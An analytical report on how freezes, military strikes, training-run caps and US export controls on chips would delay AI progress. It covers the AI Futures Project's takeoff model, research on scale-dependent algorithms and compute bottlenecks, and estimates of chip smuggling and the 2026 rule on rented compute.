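The AI Futures Project's model shows how much this depends on the starting date. With the parameters of one of the model's developers, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030 and superintelligence follows 1.33 years later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* defines superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

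| Growth in training and experiment compute stops | Automated Coder arrives | From Automated Coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

The 2027 freeze makes the wait for the Automated Coder about four times as long. A rough calculation explains why. About 70 per cent of the growth in research effort comes from having more experiment compute, and the rest comes from having more human researchers. Without new compute, algorithmic progress slows gradually towards 30 per cent of its former pace, averaging perhaps 50 per cent over the 12 years to 2039. The freeze also stops training compute from growing, which halves progress again.

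The 2029 freeze begins only about 14 months before the Automated Coder is due, so a shortfall has little time to build up, and the wait for the Automated Coder less than doubles. By the time it arrives, the developer has gone more than two years without new chips. Getting from there to superintelligence then takes three times as long as it would have without the freeze. This may be a slight underestimate, because the model leaves out AI's contribution to designing better chips.

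All of these results depend on when the Automated Coder would otherwise have arrived. If AI progresses faster than in the model, developers will be closer to the Automated Coder when a freeze starts on a given date, so the freeze will delay it less.

If compute stopped growing when the Automated Coder arrived, reaching superintelligence would take another 1.33 to 4 years. A permanent tenfold cut at that moment would make this about 6 times as long, or 8 to 24 years. The two figures come from different parameter settings, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

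Another informal estimate is that a fivefold cut in compute would slow algorithmic progress about twofold, with the same human researchers as today. It assumes algorithmic progress is proportional to compute raised to a power of about 0.5, which gives a slowdown of $5^{0.5}$, or about 2.2. Survey answers collected for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, suggest a power of 0.43, which gives 2.0.

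Once AI does all the research, a fivefold cut also leaves the developer with a fifth as many AI researchers, though each thinks as fast as before. Having fewer researchers matters less than having slower ones would, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Allowing for the lost researchers raises the power to about 0.75 and the slowdown to 3.3. The estimate used is slightly higher, at 3.5, because compute for experiments would probably matter more in fully automated research than it does now.

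With the same exponent, a tenfold cut in compute would slow algorithmic progress 5.6-fold, which is close to the sixfold result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sixfold figure covers all progress, including the effect of smaller training runs, and both estimates rely on similar guesses about how much research depends on compute.

### Early and late losses

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* models military strikes on data centres and chip factories. It sets a target level of effective compute for superintelligence, projects each country's compute, and uses the AI Futures Project's model of software progress to calculate how long an attack would delay each country in reaching the target. In one run, the leading developer loses 90 per cent of its present and future compute, and the attacker also damages the chip supply chain. An early attack delays superintelligence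 by about 7.5 years in both the United States and China. The delay shrinks to six months as the attack date nears the point when training would have finished.

Part of the reason is that a late loss leaves less progress to slow down. With a sixfold slowdown, a developer two years from its goal would be delayed by ten years, while one a month away would be delayed by five months.

A developer near the end can also protect its last training run by stopping everything else, instead of cutting all its research compute in proportion as the sixfold estimate assumes. If felipecalerof is right that the final run uses about 10 per cent of research and development compute, a developer left with a tenth of its chips could still finish that run on schedule.

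Whether the lost compute is replaced matters as much as timing. Suppose a country's compute would triple every year, and an attack destroys 90 per cent of what it has today but doesn't stop new deliveries. After one year the country has 2.1 times its original compute instead of 3 times, or 70 per cent of what it would have had without the attack. After two years it has 8.1 times instead of 9, or 90 per cent. This is why *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* finds that destroying even 90 per cent of a country's existing compute, and nothing else, hardly changes the date of superintelligence.

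Attacks on chip factories have longer-lasting effects than attacks on data centres. A handful of plants make nearly all leading AI chips, and destroying them could remove more than 90 per cent of future supply for years. The largest resulting delay is nearly ten times the largest from striking data centres. The delay shrinks if the attack comes closer to superintelligence, because the developer has already installed most of the chips it needs. It shrinks more slowly if the attacker strikes data centres as well, because a country that has lost its existing chips depends more on new ones. The delays are longest when the attacker also keeps destroying 90 per cent of new compute every month.

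The country under attack can respond by giving most of its surviving compute to its leading developer. In the model, the developer receives nine tenths of it and uses it only for research. If the developer had 15 per cent of national compute before the attack and used 37 per cent of that to serve customers, its research compute was a little over 9 per cent of the national total. After a 90 per cent loss, nine tenths of the remainder is 9 per cent of the original total, so the developer has almost as much research compute as before. In the model, this response nearly cancels the effect of the combined attack on data centres and chip factories. If the attacker strikes only the supply chain, the leading developer can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

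Overall, *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* puts the likely delay from attacks at one to five years, or no more than three if the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence. These figures assume that the country rebuilds on its original schedule, whatever the cost. Private investors and insurers might refuse to pay for data centres that could become targets, and the delay would then be longer unless the government paid instead.

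An agreement to shut data centres could keep compute low for as long as the parties complied, so its effect would be closer to the sixfold slowdown than to the delay from a single attack. It would still gain more time if it started early, when governments have the least evidence that AI is dangerous enough to justify a shutdown.

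## Can better algorithms make up for missing compute?

Better algorithms can make up for some missing compute, because they let a developer reach the same capability with a smaller training run. How much they make up for depends on whether researchers with few chips can still find better methods, and on how much those methods help a developer who can train only small models. For example, the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, took little compute to develop, but most of its benefit comes in large training runs.

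### What it takes to find a better method

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 methods used in two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. All 36 concern pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. For each method, Barnett added up the operations in the experiments of the paper that introduced it and noted the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many of the methods could have been developed under a cap on total operations or on hardware speed.

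Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A cap at the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would still have allowed about half of the methods Barnett studied, and so would a cap of eight Nvidia H100 chips. The Transformer would have fallen well within both caps, because its inventors used $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations on eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100.

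A cap on operations and a cap on hardware block different methods. Nine of the 36 methods took almost no operations to develop, mostly because they are faster ways to do the same calculation, so nobody had to train a full model to check the result. But several of those nine needed large clusters. PTD-P, a way of splitting a training run across many chips, needed hardware equal to about 480 H100s. Based on Barnett's table, only a little over a third of the methods could have been developed under both caps.

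New methods also take more compute to develop than older ones did. Among methods that took a significant number of operations to develop, the number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used rose about 2.1-fold. The speed that a dollar buys rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trends continue, a typical new method in 2028 will take $10^{24}$ operations and about 1,000 H100s to develop, and a cap that would have allowed half of the older methods would block most new ones. But part of the trend may be due to researchers having more compute, not needing more. As Barnett points out, researchers short of compute would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones early.

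His figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They therefore understate how much compute researchers used, though not necessarily how much they needed.

### Counting methods and weighting them

Barnett counts every method equally, although some save far more compute than others. Researchers measure this saving as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a method reduces the training compute needed for a given level of performance. A method that halves the compute needed has a gain of 2.

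*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates gains from published results. It puts the gain from the Transformer at 20 to 50, and the gain from mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, at 7 to 11. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, and rotary position embedding, which encodes the order of words, each have an estimated gain of about 1.7.

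When methods differ this much in their gains, the number a cap allows can be a poor guide to progress. Suppose a cap allows nine methods that each make training 1.2 times as efficient, and blocks a tenth that makes it 50 times as efficient. The cap allows 90 per cent of the methods, but together they make training only about 5 times as efficient, compared with about 260 times for all ten.

Weighting the methods in Barnett's catalogue by their gains would make compute caps look weaker, because the Transformer has the largest gain and was among the methods that needed the least compute to develop. The better objection to his conclusion is that the Transformer's gain varies.

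### Methods that need scale to pay off

Sanderson and colleagues divide methods into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help small models little or even harm them. To test this division, they trained small versions of GPT-2 with different methods added and compared how many training steps each needed to reach the same loss, a measure of a model's error in predicting text.

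| Method added | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster implementation of attention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two rows are variants of attention, the Transformer's mechanism for relating words to each other, that use fewer computing resources. They made the smaller model worse and left the larger one about the same. Sanderson and colleagues take this as support for calling them compute-dependent. But by the reported ratios, neither variant beat the unmodified model, so the experiment did not show a gain that appears with scale. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods also changed, falling by half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two of the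 ratios also conflict with the losses in the same table. In the larger model, both attention variants reached a lower loss than the unmodified version, which by the paper's definition should mean a gain of at least 1.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, provide stronger evidence. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older network design, at a range of sizes. In both designs, the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of training compute $C$:

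$$L_{\text{LSTM}} \propto C^{-0.067} \qquad L_{\text{Transformer}} \propto C^{-0.093}$$

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute increases, so its advantage grows with scale. To match a Transformer trained with compute $C$, an LSTM needs compute proportional to $C^{0.093/0.067}$, or about $C^{1.39}$. The gain, which is the ratio of the two amounts, therefore grows as $C^{0.39}$, or by a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments it rose from about 8 to 29. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives a gain of 352 for the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers.

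The other scale-dependent change they identify is a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. The older rule, known as Kaplan scaling, gave too little of the extra compute to text, partly because its inventors had worked with small models. The newer rule, Chinchilla scaling, has a gain of about 3.7 at the scale of 2023. Barnett's catalogue puts the compute needed to develop it at about $10^{23}$ operations, so a cap at GPT-2's level would have blocked it.

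Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of this gain on a logarithmic scale, and all the other methods in the estimate add a factor of only 2.6. An earlier statistical study of published models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated the gain from the Transformer at only 7.2-fold, about a fifth of all algorithmic progress over nine years.

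The exact total is uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho objects that the experiments stop about five orders of magnitude below the training runs they are meant to explain. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction would put the total at 485 or about 36,000. Either way, the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it. Few people have tried to make LSTMs work well at scale, though, so better settings for them could narrow the gap.

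Scale dependence changes the forecast for the years after a cut in compute, but it doesn't make the immediate damage worse. A developer that already uses Transformers and loses nine tenths of its training compute can still train a Transformer with the remaining tenth, however much compute an LSTM would have needed. In forecasts based on the formula $C_{\text{eff}} = A \times C$, a modeller who freezes $C$ usually lets software efficiency, $A$, keep growing at its measured rate. If much of that measured growth came from running an old method on more chips, the freeze would stop that part of the growth too.

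### How long a cap on training runs would last

Researchers can directly measure progress that doesn't come from more compute by training old and new designs with the same compute budget. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares public model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025 this way, using up to $10^{19}$ operations per run and ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text produced a gain of 12.0 over the period, and better model designs produced a gain of 3.7. Combining the newest design with the newest text improved efficiency about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over six years.

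The 15-fold gain is much less than the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two separate gains would suggest. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared a small modern Transformer with an LSTM. The modern design had a 7.9-fold gain overall, while multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching to the Transformer, gave 21.7-fold. Estimates that multiply gains measured one at a time therefore tend to exaggerate progress.

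Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, compares algorithmic progress with and without growth in training compute. When compute grew, efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025. With compute fixed at $10^{18}$ operations, efficiency doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the Transformer. The exact months are doubtful because they are based on a larger total efficiency gain than Gundlach and colleagues now report, apparently from an earlier version of their paper.

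Epoch AI's best guess is much higher, at about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The estimate covers both pre-training and post-training, the later stages in which developers adapt a model to tasks. Epoch AI attributes much of the progress to better data, including AI-generated text.

The difference matters for any fixed limit on training compute. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at $10^{24}$ operations. The table shows how long it would take for better algorithms to let a run of that size match a run of $10^{26}$ operations that used the methods available at the start.

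| Source of the estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, fixed compute | 1.57-fold | 10 years |
| Forethought, fixed compute | 1.9-fold | 7 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 4 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 years |

The two slower rates come from very small models and leave out post-training. The two faster rates probably include gains that depended on larger training runs. None of the four reflects research under a real restriction, because researchers had more compute for experiments every year. If a restriction also cut experiment compute, progress could be slower than any of these rates.

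Forethought concludes that if most gains depend on scale, a hard cap on training runs would stay effective for longer than earlier estimates implied, and governments would have less reason to restrict research as well. The same argument counts against plans that let training runs grow while holding algorithms back. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, training runs grow from $10^{26}$ operations to $10^{32}$ by 2035. Good methods are easier to notice at larger scales. At today's scale, for example, even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM. Some methods that do nothing today might also become useful in larger runs. A freeze after a long build-up could therefore leave researchers with more to discover than a freeze today.

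The evidence on recent methods is thinner. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture of experts has a constant gain of 2, but Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7 and 20 at different scales, and that the gain rises with compute. The gain from reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, because a model has to succeed at a task sometimes before rewards can improve it, though nobody has measured how this gain changes with compute. However, Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a more likely explanation than scale-dependent methods.

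### Unlimited AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips

So far the evidence comes from research by people. AI systems could supply far more research labour, and Forethought's research note on compute bottlenecks examines how much that would help if the number of chips stayed the same. It uses a standard economic formula with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

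Here $Y$ is the pace of software progress, $K$ is research compute and $L$ is research labour, all relative to today. The weight on compute is $\alpha$, and $\rho$ sets how easily one input can replace the other. When $\rho$ is negative and labour grows without limit, the labour term shrinks towards zero, and the pace approaches a ceiling of $\alpha^{1/\rho}K$. Forethought gives compute and labour equal weight, so $\alpha$ is 0.5. With $\rho$ at −0.2 and compute unchanged, the ceiling is $0.5^{-5}$, or 32 times today's pace.

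The ceiling depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. A weight of 0.3 on compute would raise it to about 410, and a weight of 0.7 would lower it to 6. Research speed also approaches the ceiling slowly as labour increases. With equal weights, 100 times as much labour makes research 6 times as fast, and 100,000 times as much makes it 20 times as fast.

The ceiling on the pace of research is proportional to compute, so a developer left with a tenth of its chips could never exceed 3.2 times today's pace. The same formula gives the labour needed to maintain today's pace after such a cut.

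| $\rho$ | Ceiling with compute unchanged | Labour needed to offset a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 10 times today's |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 20 times |
| −0.2 | 32 | 81 times |
| −0.4 | 6 | No amount is enough |
| −1 | 2 | No amount is enough |

A real cut would reduce the supply of AI labour too, just when the developer needed more of it. The table also covers only the search for better methods. The developer would still have less compute for training, which is partly why a tenfold cut leads to an estimated sixfold slowdown in the AI Futures Project's model.

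### Evidence for and against a bottleneck

Economists' estimates of $\rho$ in other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100. For AI research, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) looks at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to falling compute prices. If a company buys much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, the two inputs are probably good substitutes.

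The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58 when compute was measured in operations. Any value above 1 means that compute would impose no ceiling on progress. The estimate fell to about zero when compute was measured by the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs. Such experiments have become more expensive because the largest runs have grown faster than compute has become cheaper. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues rests on a similar assumption.

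The data can't show which of the two results is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume, from a single report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note, thinks $\rho$ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Estimates from manufacturing compare factories whose ratios of labour to capital differ perhaps twofold, while AI could multiply research labour many thousands of times. These estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that a company would progress about 6 times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best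 one. If that is right, it is hard to believe that unlimited superhuman labour could speed up progress by at most 6 times.

Davidson also argues that better algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips. This helps less if the experiments have to be close in size to the largest training runs, but he replies that such experiments have become rarer over the past decade and algorithmic progress has not slowed. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, counters that an experiment leading companies now consider small can use hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal a method whose benefits depend on scale. Scale dependence also weakens Davidson's evidence, because if part of the measured progress came from using old methods in larger runs, the discovery of new methods could have slowed without showing up in the trend.

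Epoch AI adds that models of AI-driven research usually leave out training compute as a source of software progress. An AI system might find a method using little compute and still lack the chips to benefit from it. Two models from autumn 2026 handle this differently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes shortages of compute for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers, any of which can weaken the feedback from better AI to faster research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies when AI can replace human researchers and leaves out limits on experiment and training compute, so its results do not apply to a world with fewer chips.

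The two sides disagree about the bottleneck but give similar odds. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software progress alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold within a year. Ho expects strong compute bottlenecks but still gives progress on that scale about a 15 per cent chance.

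## How far do chip controls set back the country they target?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls have made compute scarcer and more expensive there, but Chinese companies have smuggled chips in and rented others abroad, and their best models have stayed about six months behind American ones. A rule that took effect in November 2026 also restricts such rentals. It could delay the growth of China's compute by about half a year, and would probably delay Chinese models by less.

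China's chip supply also depends on its own government, which in 2026 kept out hundreds of thousands of chips that the US government had agreed to let Nvidia sell.

### The controls and their gaps

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It has tightened and loosened them several times, and each version left Chinese developers some way to get advanced chips.

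| Date | Change | Ways that stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts exports of advanced chips to China | Slower chips, smuggling, renting |
| October 2023 | BIS restricts more chips, and exports to other countries for Chinese companies | The H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply; smuggling; renting |
| April 2025 | BIS requires a licence for the H20, then relents in July | Smuggling, renting |
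| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider licences for the more powerful H200 | Licensed H200s, smuggling, renting |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts renting in data centres outside the United States | Smuggling, renting inside the United States |

Chinese companies could still rent computing power abroad because of how BIS worded the 2023 rule. The rule covered chips exported to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but left unclear whether this included chips whose owner only rented out their computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). Cloud companies then built data centres in Southeast Asia. Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts their investment in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion, with much of the capacity going to Chinese customers on five- to seven-year contracts. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published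 in January 2025, would have limited some of this, but BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce it (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule*).

Several comparisons from 2026 put the resulting gap between Chinese and American models at about half a year. The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and claimed that it matched the best American models. *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that a joint assessment by the US and British governments placed the model closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

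These gaps don't measure what the controls achieved, because nobody knows how far behind Chinese models would have been with unlimited chips. They are also weak evidence about what tighter controls would do, since Chinese developers were smuggling and renting chips the whole time.

### How many chips smugglers brought in

By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). This would be roughly a third of China's compute, not counting chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. The 90 per cent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the upper end smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute.

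Epoch AI estimated how many chips were smuggled into China in two ways, by counting chips diverted from legitimate supply chains and by counting chips sold to buyers in China. Each smuggled chip has to go through both stages, so the two counts should be about the same.

For the supply side, Epoch AI counted almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations described as diverted or missing. It reduced this number to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. In the largest case, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of these reached China. It then scaled the total up for undetected smuggling. Its central estimate, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, was that journalists and authorities had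 found a quarter of all diverted chips, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent. This gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI estimated the market in China by multiplying the number of sellers by their yearly sales, as CNAS had done earlier. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added some chips for buyers who arranged their own imports. This gave a median of 700,000. The final estimate averages this distribution with the supply-side one, giving more weight to the supply side.

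The agreement between the two methods is somewhat reassuring, but they are not fully independent, because both draw on some of the same press reports. In the supply-side count, two cases, Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about nine tenths of the allegedly diverted compute. One undiscovered operation of similar size would add more than a third to the known total.

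Controls can reduce a country's compute even when some chips get past them, because they raise prices. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on mainland China's unofficial market, three times as much as a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. A company with a fixed budget could therefore buy only a third as many servers.

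### A forecast for 2026 and what happened

In early 2026 the analyst Erich Grunewald forecast that China would get about 60 per cent of its new AI compute that year from legally imported H200s and about 25 per cent from Huawei's Ascend chips made in China. He expected the rest to come from smuggled chips and from Ascends that foreign factories made illegally for Huawei's proxies. His total was equivalent to 320,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, with a 90 per cent interval from 150,000 to 600,000. A B300 provides about as much compute as 2.5 H200s, so he expected China to import nearly half a million H200s.

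Changes in US policy gave good reason to expect large imports. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. The next month BIS began reviewing each licence application instead of presuming it would refuse. Among other conditions, it capped shipments to China at 50 per cent of equivalent shipments to US users, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

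But very few of the chips arrived. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to people who spoke to Reuters. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. It had let in small quantities, with several large internet companies each obtaining about 10,000. Nvidia then stopped shipping H200s to China without explaining why (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026).

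Grunewald may have forecast Nvidia's supply of H200s roughly correctly but been wrong to expect Beijing to let them in. The sources other than H200s in his forecast add up to about 130,000 B300-equivalents, which is below his 90 per cent interval. The size of the Hong Kong stockpile is uncertain, though. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the three months to 25 October. If those sales had covered 600,000 chips, each would have sold for only $4,000, far below the going rate. Either Nvidia recorded most of the sales at another time, or the stockpile is smaller than Reuters' sources believe.

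The episode shows that modellers of export controls also need to forecast what the importing government will do. An American ban on H200s in 2026 would have deprived China of only the small number of chips that Beijing let in. A modeller who assumed that China would import as many chips as it could would have greatly overestimated the ban's effect.

### The rule on rented compute

BIS announced the rule on rented compute on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if they know it will rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip speed. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China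 and technology, converts this to about 760 H100s, far fewer than training a leading model requires.

The rule also covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies and anyone who knowingly rents on their behalf. To reduce smuggling, BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Another part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to have chips made at foreign factories such as TSMC's in Taiwan.

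In early December 2026, existing rentals could continue. BIS guidance released on 1 December gives some data centre operators until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). BIS will review each request individually and has not stated its criteria. The rule is interim, and BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January.

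Its legal basis is also open to question. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

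The rule's reach is the largest unknown in ChinaTalk's model of the effects and accounts for about half of the spread in the results. The rule covers nearly all the large rentals that ChinaTalk could identify, but it has two important gaps.

The BIS measure does not apply to data centres inside the United States. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, warns in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that Chinese companies will move their rentals from Malaysia to northern Virginia unless BIS closes this gap. ChinaTalk expects BIS to close it.

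The rule also exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of a shop or video platform. Most of the known rented chips are in the Malaysian state of Johor. The operator of the two largest data centres there gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. If BIS interpreted the exemption broadly, much of this capacity could escape the rule. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a chip was ranking videos or training a language model.

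Limits on renting compute overseas should be easier to enforce than bans on smuggling. Three sites in Johor hold about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, so inspectors would have few places to visit. Smaller or better hidden rentals would be harder to find. Megaspeed, which is under criminal investigation in the United States, had planned to rent capacity from the owner of one of the three sites.

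### From a lost share to months of delay

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provided about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026, but about a third of the compute suited to frontier training, because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. That third is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, roughly as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

The model measures how much later China's compute reaches a given level than it would have without the rule. It counts installed chips, including those rented abroad, in clusters of more than 2,000. A simple version of this calculation assumes that the rule removes a constant share of a supply that grows at a constant rate:

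$$\text{delay} = D \log_2\!\left(\frac{1}{1 - s\,r}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the supply's doubling time, $s$ is the rented share and $r$ is the rule's reach. If the supply doubles every year and the rule removes a third of it, the remaining two thirds must grow 1.5-fold to make up the loss, which takes $12 \times \log_2 1.5$, or 7 months. At a reach of 70 per cent, the rule removes about 23 per cent of the supply and the delay is 4.6 months.

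Estimates of the rented share vary. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts it at nearly 25 per cent of China's compute, the Hindustan Times reports. An analyst at Hutong Research puts it at roughly 30 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. ChinaTalk was using 40 per cent in the week BIS announced the rule, before publishing the new model. The table gives the delay for each share if compute doubles every year.

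| Rented share | Delay at full reach | Delay at 70% reach |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth | 3.9 months | 2.6 months |
| A quarter | 5.0 months | 3.3 months |
| 30 per cent | 6.2 months | 4.1 months |
| A third | 7.0 months | 4.6 months |
| Two fifths | 8.8 months | 5.7 months |

In ChinaTalk's model, each additional ten percentage points of reach adds a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028, compared with only 0.6 to 0.8 months in the simple formula with a rented share of a third. If delay in ChinaTalk's model rises roughly linearly with reach, stopping all rentals would delay China's compute by almost a year. The six months in the title of ChinaTalk's analysis, *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, would then correspond to a reach of a little over half.

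Part of the difference probably comes from growth in renting. The simple formula keeps the rented share at a third, but the Institute for Progress had expected Chinese companies' rented compute to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If the rest of the supply doubled over that year, the rented share would rise to about 41 per cent, and losing all of it would delay China by 9 months. ByteDance and Alibaba had also applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, but BIS returned the applications without approving them. The consultancy SemiAnalysis had expected slower growth, with overseas leasing by China's largest cloud companies only doubling by 2029. In that case, the rented share would fall over time and the delay would shrink.

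The delay would also be longer if China's other compute grew more slowly. If China's supply doubled every 18 months instead of every 12, each delay in the table would be 50% longer, and losing a third of the supply would set China back 10.5 months. Slower growth is plausible if Chinese chipmakers are short of manufacturing capacity. The same percentage loss therefore causes a longer delay in a country that has difficulty adding chips. This is easy to miss when a model's results give only the share of compute removed.

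These delays assume that the rule keeps blocking new rentals as well as existing ones. If BIS ended today's rentals but Chinese companies could replace them elsewhere within a year, most of the delay would disappear, as with the attacks on data centres that leave the chip supply intact.

### Why models would slip by less than compute

The seven-month delay applies only to compute, which is all that ChinaTalk models. ChinaTalk expects the gap in capability to be narrower because followers can copy leaders' work through distillation or even by stealing weights.

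The formula for effective compute gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose that China's training compute doubles every year and that software efficiency rises 3.5-fold a year, the rate that Whitfill and colleagues estimate. Effective compute then grows sevenfold a year. If the rule removes a third of training compute but new methods keep arriving at the same rate, developers need 1.5-fold growth to make up the loss, which they can achieve in 2.5 months because 7^(2.5/12) is about 1.5.

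This is close to a lower limit, because it assumes that Chinese developers lose no research progress when they lose compute. They could avoid this if most of their methods came from abroad, or if they protected their experiments and gave up other uses of compute. If their methods instead depended entirely on their own experiments, losing compute would also slow their research, and software efficiency would gradually fall behind until it too was seven months late. On these assumptions, the delay in capability is between 2.5 and 7 months, or between 1.6 and 4.6 months at a reach of 70 per cent.

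China is already much further behind in compute than in capability. By Epoch AI's figures, it had about 9 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the rest of the world had about ten times as much. China would need more than three years to increase its compute tenfold at one doubling a year, yet its best models were only about six months behind. National totals exaggerate the difference somewhat, because no single American developer has all of that compute, but they still show how much a follower can do with fewer chips.

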